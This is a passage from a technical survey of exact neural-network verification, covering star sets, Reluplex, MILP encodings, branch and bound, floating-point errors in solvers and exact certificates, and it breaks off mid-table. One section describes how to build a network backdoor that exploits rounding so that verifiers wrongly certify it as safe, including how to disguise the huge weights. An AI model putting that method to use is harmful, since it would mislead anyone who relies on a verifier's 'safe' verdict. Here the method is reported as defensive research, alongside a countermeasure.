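2. **Sign test.** For each neuron, find the smallest and largest value of its sum over the star, which takes two LPs. If the sum is never negative, leave the star alone. If it is never positive, set that neuron's row in $c$ and $V$ to zero.
3. **ReLU split.** If the sum can have either sign, make two copies of the star. Add the inequality "sum ≥ 0" to one. Add "sum ≤ 0" to the other and set the neuron's row to zero.
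4. **Emptiness test.** After the last layer, add the inequalities of the forbidden region to each star and ask an LP solver whether any $\alpha$ satisfies them all. If none does for any star, the network is safe. Otherwise $\alpha$ is a counterexample.

In the small network, both neurons range from −2 to 2, and the algorithm ends with four stars, one per activation pattern. In the star where both neurons are active, the output is $2\alpha_1$. If the forbidden region is $y \ge 2.5$, the emptiness test adds the constraint $\alpha_1 \ge 1.25$, which contradicts $\alpha_1 \le 1$, so the intersection is empty.

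Stars are used because applying an affine map to one takes only a matrix product, whereas no efficient way is known to do this in high dimensions for a polytope described only by its inequalities. Each split adds one inequality, so a star never has more than $n$ inequalities beyond those of the input set. Because $\alpha$ is the input, the method can also return every counterexample, not just one. In one ACAS Xu test, 60 of the 421 final stars reached the forbidden region, and Tran and colleagues computed the full set of counterexamples in about a second.

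*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) calls this method path enumeration, since each final star corresponds to one path of active and inactive choices through the network. The paper reports 338,600 paths for one ACAS Xu property, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ conceivable patterns. The networks have only five inputs, which limits the number of non-empty patterns. The 50 neurons of the first layer cut the five-dimensional input space along 50 hyperplanes into at most about 2.4 million pieces, compared with $2^{50} \approx 10^{15}$ conceivable patterns for that layer. A 784-pixel image input does not limit the number of patterns in this way.

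Most of the improvements in nnenum, a tool by Bak and colleagues, reduce the number of LPs solved without changing which paths the algorithm explores. For example, nnenum carries one sample point along with each star. If a neuron's sum is positive at that point, one LP is enough to determine whether it can also be negative. The tool also carries a zonotope, an affine image of a box, that encloses the star. The range of a neuron over a zonotope is a simple sum, and if this range excludes zero, no LP is necessary. For the property with 338,600 paths, the implementation by Tran and colleagues took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88, partly because nnenum also ran twelve threads.

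### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Path enumeration splits whenever a neuron's input could have either sign, even if the split doesn't affect the result. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm instead searches directly for a counterexample and splits only on ReLUs whose constraints it has had to repair repeatedly.

It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs. Simplex gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It also keeps a table of equations, called the tableau, in which each equation expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the non-basic ones. If a variable is outside its bounds, simplex moves it back. It can change a non-basic variable directly. To change a basic variable, it first pivots, which means solving that variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables and substituting the result into the other equations, so that the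 two variables swap roles. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable can change within its own bounds to bring it closer, the LP has no solution.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, $a$ for its input and $h$ for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input,

$$a_1 = x, \qquad a_2 = -x, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2,$$

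where $h_i$ should equal $\max(0, a_i)$. They ask whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a $y$ between 0.5 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. Only $y$ is out of bounds, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
2. The equation $y = h_1 + h_2$ now fails, so Reluplex pivots and sets $h_1 = 0.5$.
3. All bounds hold, but $h_1 = 0.5$ while $\max(0, a_1) = 0$. Reluplex repairs the pair by raising $a_1$ to 0.5.
4. The equation $a_1 = x$ fails, so $x$ becomes 0.5. Then $a_2 = -x$ fails, so $a_2$ becomes −0.5.
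5. The second ReLU is already correct, because $\max(0, -0.5) = 0 = h_2$. Everything holds and $x = 0.5$ is the answer.

Reluplex never had to decide in advance whether either ReLU was active. In general, though, repairs could repeat indefinitely, so the implementation splits into the cases $a \ge 0$ and $a \le 0$ after repairing the same pair five times. It also uses the tableau to tighten the variables' bounds, and a bound that excludes zero settles a ReLU without a split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

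The soundness proof shows that no step of the search discards a genuine counterexample. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, tightened bounds never exclude a solution, and a split leaves every solution in at least one of the two cases. If a counterexample exists, it therefore remains a solution of at least one case, so Reluplex can't find all cases infeasible. The completeness proof uses the activation-pattern argument. Reluplex can split on every undecided ReLU, then run simplex on each case with a pivoting rule that guarantees termination.

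### Mixed-integer programming

Another option is to make the activation pattern part of the problem and give the whole thing to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute bounds $l \le a \le u$ on each neuron's sum. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the ReLU is always active or always inactive, and a linear equation describes it. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

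$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le a - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $h = a$, and the first then requires $a \ge 0$. The third reduces to $h \le u$, which is already true. If $\delta = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$, the second requires $a \le 0$, and the fourth holds because $a \ge l$. The solutions are therefore exactly the pairs with $h = \max(0, a)$.

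The numbers $l$ and $u$ are big-M constants, which must be large enough to switch off an inequality when it shouldn't apply. Any sufficiently large $M$ would be correct, but tight values make solving much faster. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$ in one test on a handwritten-digit classifier, with $M$ the larger of $-l$ and $u$, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

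Tight constants help because of how solvers search. They first let each $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary LP, and then branch on variables that come out fractional. In the small network, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both neurons. Adding the third and fourth inequalities eliminates $\delta$ and gives $h \le (a + 2)/2$, so

$$y = h_1 + h_2 \le \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

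The upper bound on $y$ from this relaxation is exactly 3, which proves $y \le 3$ without branching. The solver has to branch to rule out $y \ge 2.5$.

The number of undecided ReLUs predicts the running time much better than the total number. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same 4,804 ReLUs but different training. One had an average of 121 undecided ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. In a network with 48,064 ReLUs, only about 312 were undecided, because small changes to an image keep most neurons' inputs on the same side of zero.

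### Branch and bound

A MILP solver treats the inequalities that encode a network like any others. Bunel and colleagues instead apply branch and bound to the network directly, and show that Reluplex and several other earlier verifiers are special cases of this approach. Such verifiers differ mostly in how they split a problem and how they bound the output in each part.

For the same small network, with $y \ge 2.5$ forbidden, the relaxation above gives an upper bound of 3 on $y$ over the whole box, so the verifier splits on $h_1$. If $h_1$ is inactive, $y = h_2 \le 2$, which is below 2.5 and closes the case. If $h_1$ is active, the bound is still 3, because the relaxation allows $h_2 = 1$ at the input (1, 1). Splitting this case on $h_2$ lowers the bound to 2 in both subcases and closes them. The verifier therefore closes three cases instead of checking all four activation patterns. In a larger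 network, an early bound can rule out an enormous number of patterns at once.

The verifier could also split the input box. If it cuts the range of $x_2$ into pieces of width $w$, interval bounds give $y \le 2 + w$ wherever a piece touches $x_1 = 1$, so eight pieces of width 0.25 suffice. But if the forbidden region is $y > 2$, the verifier keeps cutting forever, because $2 + w$ exceeds 2 for every positive $w$. Splitting on ReLUs stops after at most $n$ splits along any branch, when the network is affine and an LP gives its exact maximum. ReLU splitting can therefore be complete for the real-number network even when the margin is zero. Bunel and colleagues also found that input splitting works poorly for high-dimensional inputs such as images, and developed a rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

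*Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the usual way of computing the bounds at the time, which was to relax each undecided ReLU and solve an LP for every case. These LPs become a bottleneck as networks grow. Newer verifiers mostly use bound propagation, which carries linear bounds through the layers without calling a solver. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes that these verifiers can process many cases at once on a GPU.

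Plain bound propagation isn't enough for completeness, because it ignores the inequalities that define a case. When only $h_1$ is active, for instance, $y = x_1 + x_2$. Over the whole input box the minimum of this formula is −2, but the case contains only inputs with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, so the true minimum is 0. A technique called β-CROWN puts the missing inequality back with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. On this case,

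$$y \;\ge\; y - \beta\,(x_1 + x_2),$$

since the subtracted term is never negative. With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is 0, the exact answer. Every non-negative $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for a good one by gradient steps without endangering soundness. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the best choice of multipliers gives the same bound as the LP, by the duality theorem of linear programming. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN combines this with additional inequalities that tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks it also uses the MILP formulation.

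### From days to minutes

In 2017, general-purpose solvers could barely handle the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries to four SMT solvers and to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, with a limit of four hours per query. None solved more than three. Reluplex solved all eight in under 100 seconds each. Harder properties still took Reluplex days. One needed about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more.

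The star method of Tran and colleagues was about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average, but it used 90 processor cores. In one test, it took 790 seconds on a single core, while Reluplex took 653. In 2020, nnenum settled all 180 instances of the first four ACAS Xu properties on a laptop, each within ten minutes. Reluplex had timed out on a property that covers the entire input space; nnenum found a violation after 99 minutes and hundreds of millions of paths.

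Tjeng and colleagues had meanwhile analyzed a much larger network, with 107,496 units, and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. However, they had chosen networks trained in ways that made them easier to verify, and this one misclassified 73% of the test images even without perturbation.

In the 2025 competition, the star-based tools nnenum and NNV both entered a benchmark built on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But a verifier can handle such a network only if most of its ReLUs are known in advance to be always active or always inactive over the input set, and NNV tries several approximations before it resorts to exact analysis. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the exact star method as often infeasible for very large networks. A huge network can therefore be within reach when the input set is a small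 region around one image, even though an exact verifier can fail on 300 neurons when the input set is large.

### Steps that assume exact arithmetic

An implementation could satisfy the assumptions of these proofs by computing with fractions. Katz and colleagues estimate that this is usually at least ten times slower than floating point, and a large network can require millions of pivots, with numerators and denominators that may grow along the way. Most implementations therefore round, and the proofs no longer cover them. The affected steps are these:

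| Step | Where it occurs | What the proof assumes | What rounding can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine step | Star sets | $c$ and $V$ give the network's exact function | Shift the star away from the true outputs |
| Comparison with zero | All four methods | The sign of each computed bound is right | Treat an undecided ReLU as settled, or discard a case that contains a counterexample |
| Emptiness test | All four methods | An LP declared infeasible has no solution | Miss a thin set of counterexamples, or report one that doesn't exist |
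| Pivot | Reluplex, and any simplex solver | The new equations have the same solutions as the old | Divide by a tiny number that should have been zero |
| Big-M constants | MILP | $l$ and $u$ enclose the neuron's sum, and $\delta$ is exactly 0 or 1 | Cut off real inputs, or let an inactive neuron produce a positive output |

An error threatens soundness if it removes inputs from consideration and completeness if it adds impossible ones. The emptiness test is most sensitive to error when the margin is close to zero. If $y \ge 2$ is forbidden in the small network, the counterexamples with both neurons active are the inputs with $x_1 = 1$, a single edge of the box. Raising the threshold from 2 to the next binary64 number empties this set and those for the other activation patterns, so the verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe".

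Big-M constants can magnify a small solver error. If $u = 10^6$ and the solver accepts $\delta = 10^{-6}$ as zero, an inactive neuron can output 1.

The Reluplex implementation ran in binary64. After every 5,000 pivots, it checked how well the current values satisfied the original equations, and if the total error exceeded $10^{-6}$, it rebuilt the tableau from the original one. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues write that this procedure increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness.

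## Solver tolerances, wrong verdicts and safe bounds

LP and MILP solvers mostly compute in binary64, and after thousands of rounded operations the computed point rarely satisfies the equations exactly. A solver therefore accepts any point that violates the constraints by no more than a small tolerance.

### Tolerances and the big-M leak

MILP solvers have at least two tolerances. The feasibility tolerance limits how far a point may violate an inequality. The integrality tolerance limits how far a variable may be from the whole number it should equal. Gurobi's defaults are $10^{-6}$ for feasibility and $10^{-5}$ for integrality.

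The integrality tolerance matters because of the variable $\delta$ that switches each ReLU off or on in the MILP encoding. For a ReLU with input $a$ between $l$ and $u$, it appears in both upper limits on the output $h$:

$$h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le a - l\,(1-\delta).$$

Suppose $l = -10^4$, $u = 10^4$ and $a = -5$, so that the correct output is 0. If the solver sets $\delta = 10^{-5}$, it counts this as zero and treats the ReLU as inactive. The first limit is then $10^4 \cdot 10^{-5} = 0.1$ and the second is 9,994.9, so the inactive ReLU can output 0.1. A weight of 10 in the next layer turns that into an error of 1. With $u = 2$, as in the small network, the ReLU's output error is at most $2 \cdot 10^{-5}$. Tight bounds therefore make the encoding more accurate as well as faster to solve.

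This leak only adds solutions that don't match the network's behavior. Every genuine input still has a solution with each $\delta$ exactly 0 or 1, so the tolerance alone can't exclude a real counterexample. It can produce a false one, which the verifier can detect by running the network on the input.

In *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming*, Cook, Koch and colleagues describe the same error in chip verification. A solution to their integer program would represent a fault in the chip design, but the program was constructed to have no solution. The MILP solvers SCIP 2.1 and CPLEX 12.3 still returned "optimal" solutions, with values of 83, 84 or 91 depending on the solver and its settings. Each solution violated the constraints slightly, but within the solver's tolerances.

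### How solvers lose solutions

For a verifier, the worse solver error is to report a feasible problem as infeasible, because the verifier then reports an unsafe network as safe. One source of this error is presolve, in which the solver simplifies a problem before searching. Cook and colleagues report that CPLEX 12.2 and 12.3 classified a public benchmark instance as infeasible but quickly found a solution with presolve turned off.

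MIPVerify, the MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, adds its own presolve stage, which bounds the input of each ReLU with interval arithmetic, then with LPs, and finally with MILPs that it stops early. If rounding pushes an upper bound from just above zero to zero or below, MIPVerify treats the ReLU as always inactive and removes the active case from the problem. No later step restores it.

Large constants make such failures more likely, even in problems that look harmless. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs*, a test model from an optimisation software library, has 20 integer variables and small integer coefficients. In its only solution, the variables alternate between 1 and 2. Many solvers failed on it because seven of the variables have an upper bound of a million, which allows solutions of the relaxed problem to lie far from the integer solution.

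Simplex pivots are another source of error. Suppose a variable's coefficient in some tableau row is $0.1 + 0.2 - 0.3$. It should be zero, but binary64 arithmetic gives about $5.6 \cdot 10^{-17}$. A pivot on this entry divides the row by it, which multiplies the other coefficients and their errors by about $1.8 \cdot 10^{16}$. Solvers avoid this by not pivoting on very small entries. But if a small entry is truly nonzero, and changing that variable is the only way to repair a violated bound, a solver that ignores the entry will report that the problem is infeasible.

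A verifier can also lose counterexamples before it calls a solver. For example, a network might have one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons with weighted sums $2^{53}x$, $x$ and $2^{53}x$. All three sums are non-negative, so the star algorithm never splits. The output adds the first two and subtracts the third, which gives $y = x$ in real arithmetic. If outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden, every input from 0.5 to 1 is a counterexample.

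To compute the star's matrix $V$, the algorithm multiplies the weight matrices, which requires evaluating $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. In binary64, from left to right, the result is 0, so the stored star has $y = 0$ for every input. The emptiness test checks whether $0 \ge 0.5$ and finds no solution, so the algorithm discards the star even though half of the exact star consists of counterexamples. The LP solver's answer is correct for the LP it received, but rounding had already made that LP wrong.

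### Monitoring round-off

Reluplex rebuilds its tableau when its current values no longer fit the original equations, and its successor, Marabou, has a similar check. The check measures only whether the current point nearly satisfies the equations. But a "safe" verdict requires that no point satisfies all the constraints. Simplex infers this from the signs of the coefficients in a single tableau row, and a rounding error can flip the sign of a tiny coefficient while the equations still hold to many digits. Rebuilding the tableau also doesn't reopen cases the search has already closed. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify give occasional wrong results on large benchmarks.

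### A network designed to mislead the verifier

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that an attacker can cause such errors on purpose. Their simplest network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + \sigma A), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(\omega B - \omega + 1),$$

where $\sigma$ is below −2 and $\omega$ is enormous. The outputs are $y_1 = C$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2C)$, and the network picks the first class if $y_1 \ge y_2$.

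If $x \le \tfrac12$, then $A = 0$, $B = 1$ and $C = \omega - \omega + 1 = 1$, so the network outputs the first class. If $x$ is even slightly above $\tfrac12$, $B$ falls below 1 and $\omega$ magnifies the difference enough to make $C$ zero, so the network outputs the second class.

A program that adds the 1 before it subtracts $\omega$ gets 0 instead, because in binary64 $\omega + 1$ rounds to $\omega$ when $\omega$ is at least $2^{54}$. The switch then appears to be off for every input. The deployed network in the attack adds the bias last and computes 1, as real arithmetic does, so the verifier is wrong about both the deployed network and its real-arithmetic version. The verifier's user can't easily fix this by specifying the order of additions, because commercial solvers rearrange the problem with proprietary heuristics.

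Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether every input in the range gets the same class as $x = 0.75$. This is false, since every input up to $\tfrac12$ gets the other class. They tried 500 values of $\sigma$, each with 17 values of $\omega$ from $2^{54}$ to $2^{70}$, using Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK. All three solvers reported that the search for a counterexample was infeasible for every combination, so MIPVerify's verdict was incorrectly "safe" each time.

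Anyone who inspects the network would notice a weight of $2^{54}$. The attacker can hide it by spreading $\omega$ over many layers, so that $\omega$ appears only as a product of smaller weights. The average weight is then about 6.5 with 20 layers and about 2.1 with 50. For $\omega$ above $2^{54}$, MIPVerify gave the wrong verdict on every disguised network. At exactly $2^{54}$, it gave the wrong verdict with all three solvers on between 92% and 99% of them, depending on $\sigma$ and the number of layers.

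### The backdoor

The switch is more dangerous inside a useful network. Zombori and colleagues added it to an MNIST classifier already trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They set the switch to turn on when the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, which never happens in MNIST because that pixel is always 0.

The altered network makes two copies of the ten class scores, one shifted by one position. Depending on the switch, it subtracts 2,000 from every score in one copy or the other, making them all negative, so the next ReLUs set them to zero. It then adds the two copies. The network gives its original answer when the switch is off and the next digit when it is on, so a 3 becomes a 4. The attacker could choose any other behavior instead.

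Raising one pixel above 0.05 is well within the allowed distance of 0.1, so the correct result is that no test image is robust. MIPVerify with Gurobi instead reported an error rate of 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

The other verifiers gave mixed results:

| Verifier | Method | Small network | Classifier with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | MILP | Wrong in every setting | Missed the backdoor |
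| ReluVal | Symbolic intervals | Correct | Couldn't process it |
| Neurify | Symbolic intervals and LP | Wrong for radii above about 0.85 | "Safe" for all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Star sets | Correct, but wrong after a small change to the network | "Safe" for 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for 800 |
| RefinePoly | Bound propagation and MILP | Not tested | "Safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |

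Zombori and colleagues call these runs preliminary, and they didn't tune the tools. Neurify's failure may be an ordinary bug, since infinities and NaNs appeared among its bounds. ReluVal's correct answer is limited evidence that it is sound, because its code widens intervals by a fixed constant and the team suspected that an attack designed for it would work. RefinePoly is perhaps the most informative case. It builds on DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues designed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, but it also calls a MILP solver, and it still gave 33 wrong "safe" verdicts.

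Ordinary attacks were better than the verifiers at finding the single-pixel backdoor. A gradient search found it for over 30% of the images, and another attack found it for over 90%. When Zombori and colleagues replaced the single pixel with a nine-pixel pattern, both attacks missed the backdoor too.

### Perturbing the weights

The proposed defence changes every weight $w$ by a random amount of at most $\varepsilon|w|$ before verification. A relative change of $10^{-9}$ barely affects an ordinary network, but it makes the two large weights in the attack network differ by millions. They therefore no longer cancel, and the 1 that rounding used to erase is irrelevant.

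About half the time, the difference is negative, so $C$ is always zero and the backdoor stays off. Otherwise, $C$ is a huge positive number whenever the switch should be on, so the backdoor still works, but the solver can now detect it.

Zombori and colleagues tested the perturbed small networks, including the disguised ones, in which the switch still worked, and MIPVerify with Gurobi found the true behavior every time. For the classifier with the backdoor, it depended on the size of the perturbation:

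| $\varepsilon$ | Images for which the verifier found the backdoor |
|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 75.85% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 91.03% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 98.3% |

The original classifier kept its accuracy at all three settings, and its verified error rate changed only at $10^{-3}$, from 4.38% to 4.37%.

A single perturbation may disable the backdoor, and then a clean verdict is true of the perturbed network but not of the submitted one. The verifier can repeat the test with new random perturbations, or the certifying authority can approve only the perturbed copy. Either way, the defence relies on $\varepsilon\omega$ being much larger than 1, and it was designed for this particular cancellation. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks exist. They also doubt that a more precise solver would be enough, since an attacker could then exploit rounding in the network itself.

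### Safe bounds from inaccurate solutions

A more general remedy is to accept the solver's errors and recompute only the number that determines the verdict. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published a method for this in 2004, and Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues review it in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*.

Suppose we want to minimise $c \cdot x$ subject to $Ax \le b$, where every variable lies in a known interval, $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$. Choose any vector of multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$, with one entry per inequality. At every feasible $x$, the entries of $b - Ax$ are non-negative, so $\lambda \cdot (b - Ax)$ is too. Subtracting it can only lower the objective:

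$$c \cdot x \;\ge\; c \cdot x - \lambda \cdot (b - Ax) \;=\; -b \cdot \lambda + (c + A^{\mathsf T}\lambda) \cdot x.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$, and its minimum over the box is easy to find. Write $r = c + A^{\mathsf T}\lambda$. Each variable goes to its lower bound if $r_j$ is positive and to its upper bound if $r_j$ is negative. Hence

$$c \cdot x \;\ge\; -b \cdot \lambda + \sum_j \min(r_j l_j,\; r_j u_j).$$

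The bound is valid for any nonnegative $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ gives the exact minimum, by LP duality, and a worse one gives a lower value. A solver's approximate multipliers can therefore be used once the program has replaced any negative entries with zero.

The program still has to evaluate the formula safely:

1. Compute each $r_j$ twice, rounding down and then up, to obtain an interval that contains the exact value.
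2. For each variable, take the smallest product of an endpoint of that interval and an endpoint of $[l_j, u_j]$, rounding down.
3. Add these products to $-b \cdot \lambda$, rounding down throughout.

Keil states in *Verified Linear Programming* that computing the bound takes on the order of $n^2$ operations when every variable has finite bounds. That is about as many as multiplying a matrix by a vector takes, and far fewer than solving the LP takes.

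To test whether a set is empty, set $c = 0$. The objective is then zero at every point, so if the lower bound comes out positive, no feasible point can exist. In the small network, consider the star in which both neurons are active, with $y \ge 2.5$ forbidden. The two variables lie between −1 and 1, and the inequalities are

$$-\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \le 0, \qquad -\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0, \qquad -2\alpha_1 \le -2.5.$$

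The multipliers $\lambda = (0, 0, 1)$ give $-b \cdot \lambda = 2.5$ and $r = (-2, 0)$. The minimum of $-2\alpha_1$ over the box is −2, so the bound is 0.5 and the star is empty.

Suppose the solver instead returns $(0.01, 0, 1)$. Then $r = (-2.01, -0.01)$, its minimum over the box is −2.02, and the bound is 0.48, which is also a proof. The proof still works in decimal arithmetic with two significant digits. Rounding down turns −2.01 into −2.1, the sum $-2.1 - 0.01$ becomes −2.2, and the bound is 0.3.

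A wrong sign in the formula is much more serious than a bad multiplier. Guilbeau and colleagues found that the published pseudocode for a related version of the bound added $c$ where it should have subtracted it. On a small investment problem whose true minimum is −18,000, the published pseudocode returned −3,022.57, which is too high to be a valid lower bound. The corrected version returned −18,962.81. More than thirty papers had cited the method without reporting the mistake, and Guilbeau and colleagues noticed it only when their own software produced contradictory results.

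In a full MILP or branch-and-bound search, the program applies the safe bound to every case it closes. If the cases cover all inputs and each has a positive safe bound, the "safe" verdict is true of the real-number network. Presolve steps and any inequalities the solver adds must also be valid despite floating-point error, because a single invalid one can remove a counterexample before the bound is computed.

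The same applies to the LP itself. In the example with $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, the stored star was empty, and a safe bound would have confirmed it. To avoid this, the verifier can give every neuron its own variable and equation, so that the coefficients are the network's stored weights and not rounded products of them. An equation is two inequalities, so the bound still applies. With this LP, no choice of multipliers can prove that the attack network of Zombori and colleagues is safe, because a counterexample exists and the lower bound can't exceed zero at a feasible point.

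### Where the box comes from

The bound requires finite limits on every variable, which general-purpose optimisation problems often lack. Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, found that 31 of their 59 test problems had at least one variable without such limits. If a variable lacks a limit and its $r_j$ is nonzero, the bound can be minus infinity.

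Verification problems normally give a lower and upper bound for each input, such as each pixel of an image or each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. A star uses only the input variables, so it needs no other bounds. If the LP also has a variable for each neuron, the verifier can compute the range of each such variable layer by layer, using interval arithmetic with directed rounding.

These ranges still have to be reasonably small. Steffy and Wolter show that the loss from inaccurate multipliers is a sum over the variables, where each term is the error in a variable's dual equation times one of that variable's bounds. If 10,000 neurons have ranges up to $10^4$ and each equation is off by $10^{-9}$, the total loss can reach 0.1.

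### Which verifiers use these bounds

The idea that any multiplier gives a valid bound is common in neural network verification. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) introduced a verifier based on it, and *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) trains a second network to propose the multipliers. The multiplier $\beta$ in β-CROWN plays the same role. In all these methods, a badly chosen multiplier makes the bound looser but not unsound. Floating-point error in the final evaluation can still make it unsound, because rounding to nearest can push a bound from just below zero to just above it.

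Tsao and Talbot tested current tools on nine small benchmark instances in 2026, with the tools' attack stages turned off (*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*). α,β-CROWN, using its default branch and bound, returned "safe" for two instances in which other tools found counterexamples. It had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used a different configuration that included attacks. Tsao and Talbot attribute the two "safe" results to floating-point error, though their experiment doesn't distinguish rounding from other bugs.

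Verifiers that combine these bounds with directed rounding throughout a complete search are rare. Jia and Rinard wrote in 2021 that exact or conservative MILP solvers were slow and that nobody had applied them to neural networks. Murray lists a 2024 MILP method by Yang and colleagues among the few that don't assume real arithmetic in the network. But Tsao and Talbot point out that tools that use directed rounding in bound propagation typically still call an ordinary MILP solver when they need completeness. RefinePoly's 33 wrong verdicts came from such a combination.

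### Where completeness is lost

A safe bound replaces wrong "safe" verdicts with "unknown" ones. How often this happens depends mainly on the margin. In the small network, move the forbidden region to $y \ge 2 + m$, so that the margin is $m$, and let the solver return the multipliers $(\eta, 0, 1)$, where $\eta$ is an error. The bound is then

$$(2 + m) - (2 + 2\eta) = m - 2\eta,$$

which proves that the star is empty only if $\eta < m/2$. An error of $10^{-9}$ is harmless at a margin of 0.5 but fatal at a margin of $10^{-9}$. Better multipliers help until the rounding in the evaluation itself is as large as the margin.

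Branching can sometimes resolve a case that fails, because each split adds an inequality or shrinks the box. But once every ReLU is fixed, the verifier can only split the inputs, which may take an impractical number of pieces. It then has to return "unknown" or pass the case to an exact rational solver. Cook and colleagues built a MILP solver that uses quickly computed safe bounds for most cases and an exact rational LP solver where those bounds are too weak. They found it only moderately slower than a floating-point solver restricted to the same basic branch and bound.

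## Certificates checked in exact arithmetic

A verifier can search in binary64 and still have its verdict checked exactly. It records the multipliers with which it closed each case and passes this record, called a certificate, to a separate program that redoes only the final sums in fractions. An error in the search may produce a certificate that fails the check, but it can't make a false claim pass.

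The checker needs an exact copy of the network, which the stored weights provide. Every finite floating-point number is an integer times a power of two, so it is rational. For example, the binary32 number closest to 0.1 is exactly $13{,}421{,}773/2^{27}$. Sums and products of rational numbers are rational, and a ReLU maps rational inputs to rational outputs. A program that allows integers of any length can therefore represent the real-number network and run it on any rational input without error.

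### Farkas' lemma

According to Farkas' lemma, a system of linear inequalities $Av \le b$ has no solution exactly when there are multipliers $\lambda$, one per inequality, with

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^{\mathsf T} A = 0, \qquad \lambda^{\mathsf T} b < 0.$$

Such multipliers rule out a solution. If some $v$ satisfied the system, multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results would give $0 = \lambda^{\mathsf T} A v \le \lambda^{\mathsf T} b < 0$. By the lemma, every infeasible system has such multipliers, and they can be chosen to be rational if all entries of $A$ and $b$ are rational.

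In the small network with $y \ge 2.5$ forbidden, $y = 2x_1$ when both neurons are active. A counterexample with this activation pattern would have to satisfy $-2x_1 \le -2.5$ and $x_1 \le 1$. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives $0 \le -0.5$, a contradiction. The multipliers 1 and 2, with zeros for all other inequalities, are the certificate for this pattern.

Multipliers from a floating-point solver often violate the condition $\lambda^{\mathsf T} A = 0$ slightly. For instance, $3v \le 1$ and $-v \le -\tfrac12$ contradict each other, with multipliers $\tfrac13$ and 1. The binary64 number closest to $\tfrac13$ is $(1 - 2^{-54})/3$, which makes the left side of the weighted sum $-2^{-54}v$ instead of 0, so an exact checker rejects the certificate.

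In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) use a version of the lemma that tolerates such errors. They write the linear part of the problem as equations $AV = 0$, with each variable confined to an interval, $l \le V \le u$. A certificate is a vector $w$, with entries of either sign, for which $w^{\mathsf T} A V$ is negative everywhere in that box. Any solution would make this expression zero, so there is none. The checker finds the expression's largest value by setting each variable to its upper or lower bound and adding the terms. This is the same method as for the safe bound in the previous section, but it needs no directed rounding because the checker computes with fractions. The proof remains valid despite small errors in $w$ as long as this total is still negative.

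### A proof tree for the small network

Let $a_i$ be the input of ReLU $i$, and $s_i = h_i - a_i$ the amount by which its output exceeds its input, which is never negative. The equations of the small network are then

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1 + x_2 - a_1 &= 0, & x_1 - x_2 - a_2 &= 0, & h_1 + h_2 - y &= 0,\\
h_1 - a_1 - s_1 &= 0, & h_2 - a_2 - s_2 &= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The inputs lie between −1 and 1, each $h_i$ between 0 and 2, and $y$ between 2.5 and 4. Splitting on a ReLU only changes bounds: the active case adds $a_i \ge 0$ and $s_i \le 0$, and the inactive case adds $a_i \le 0$ and $h_i \le 0$. Suppose the verifier splits on $h_1$, and then splits the active case on $h_2$. The proof tree has three leaves:

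| Leaf | $w$ | Combined expression | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
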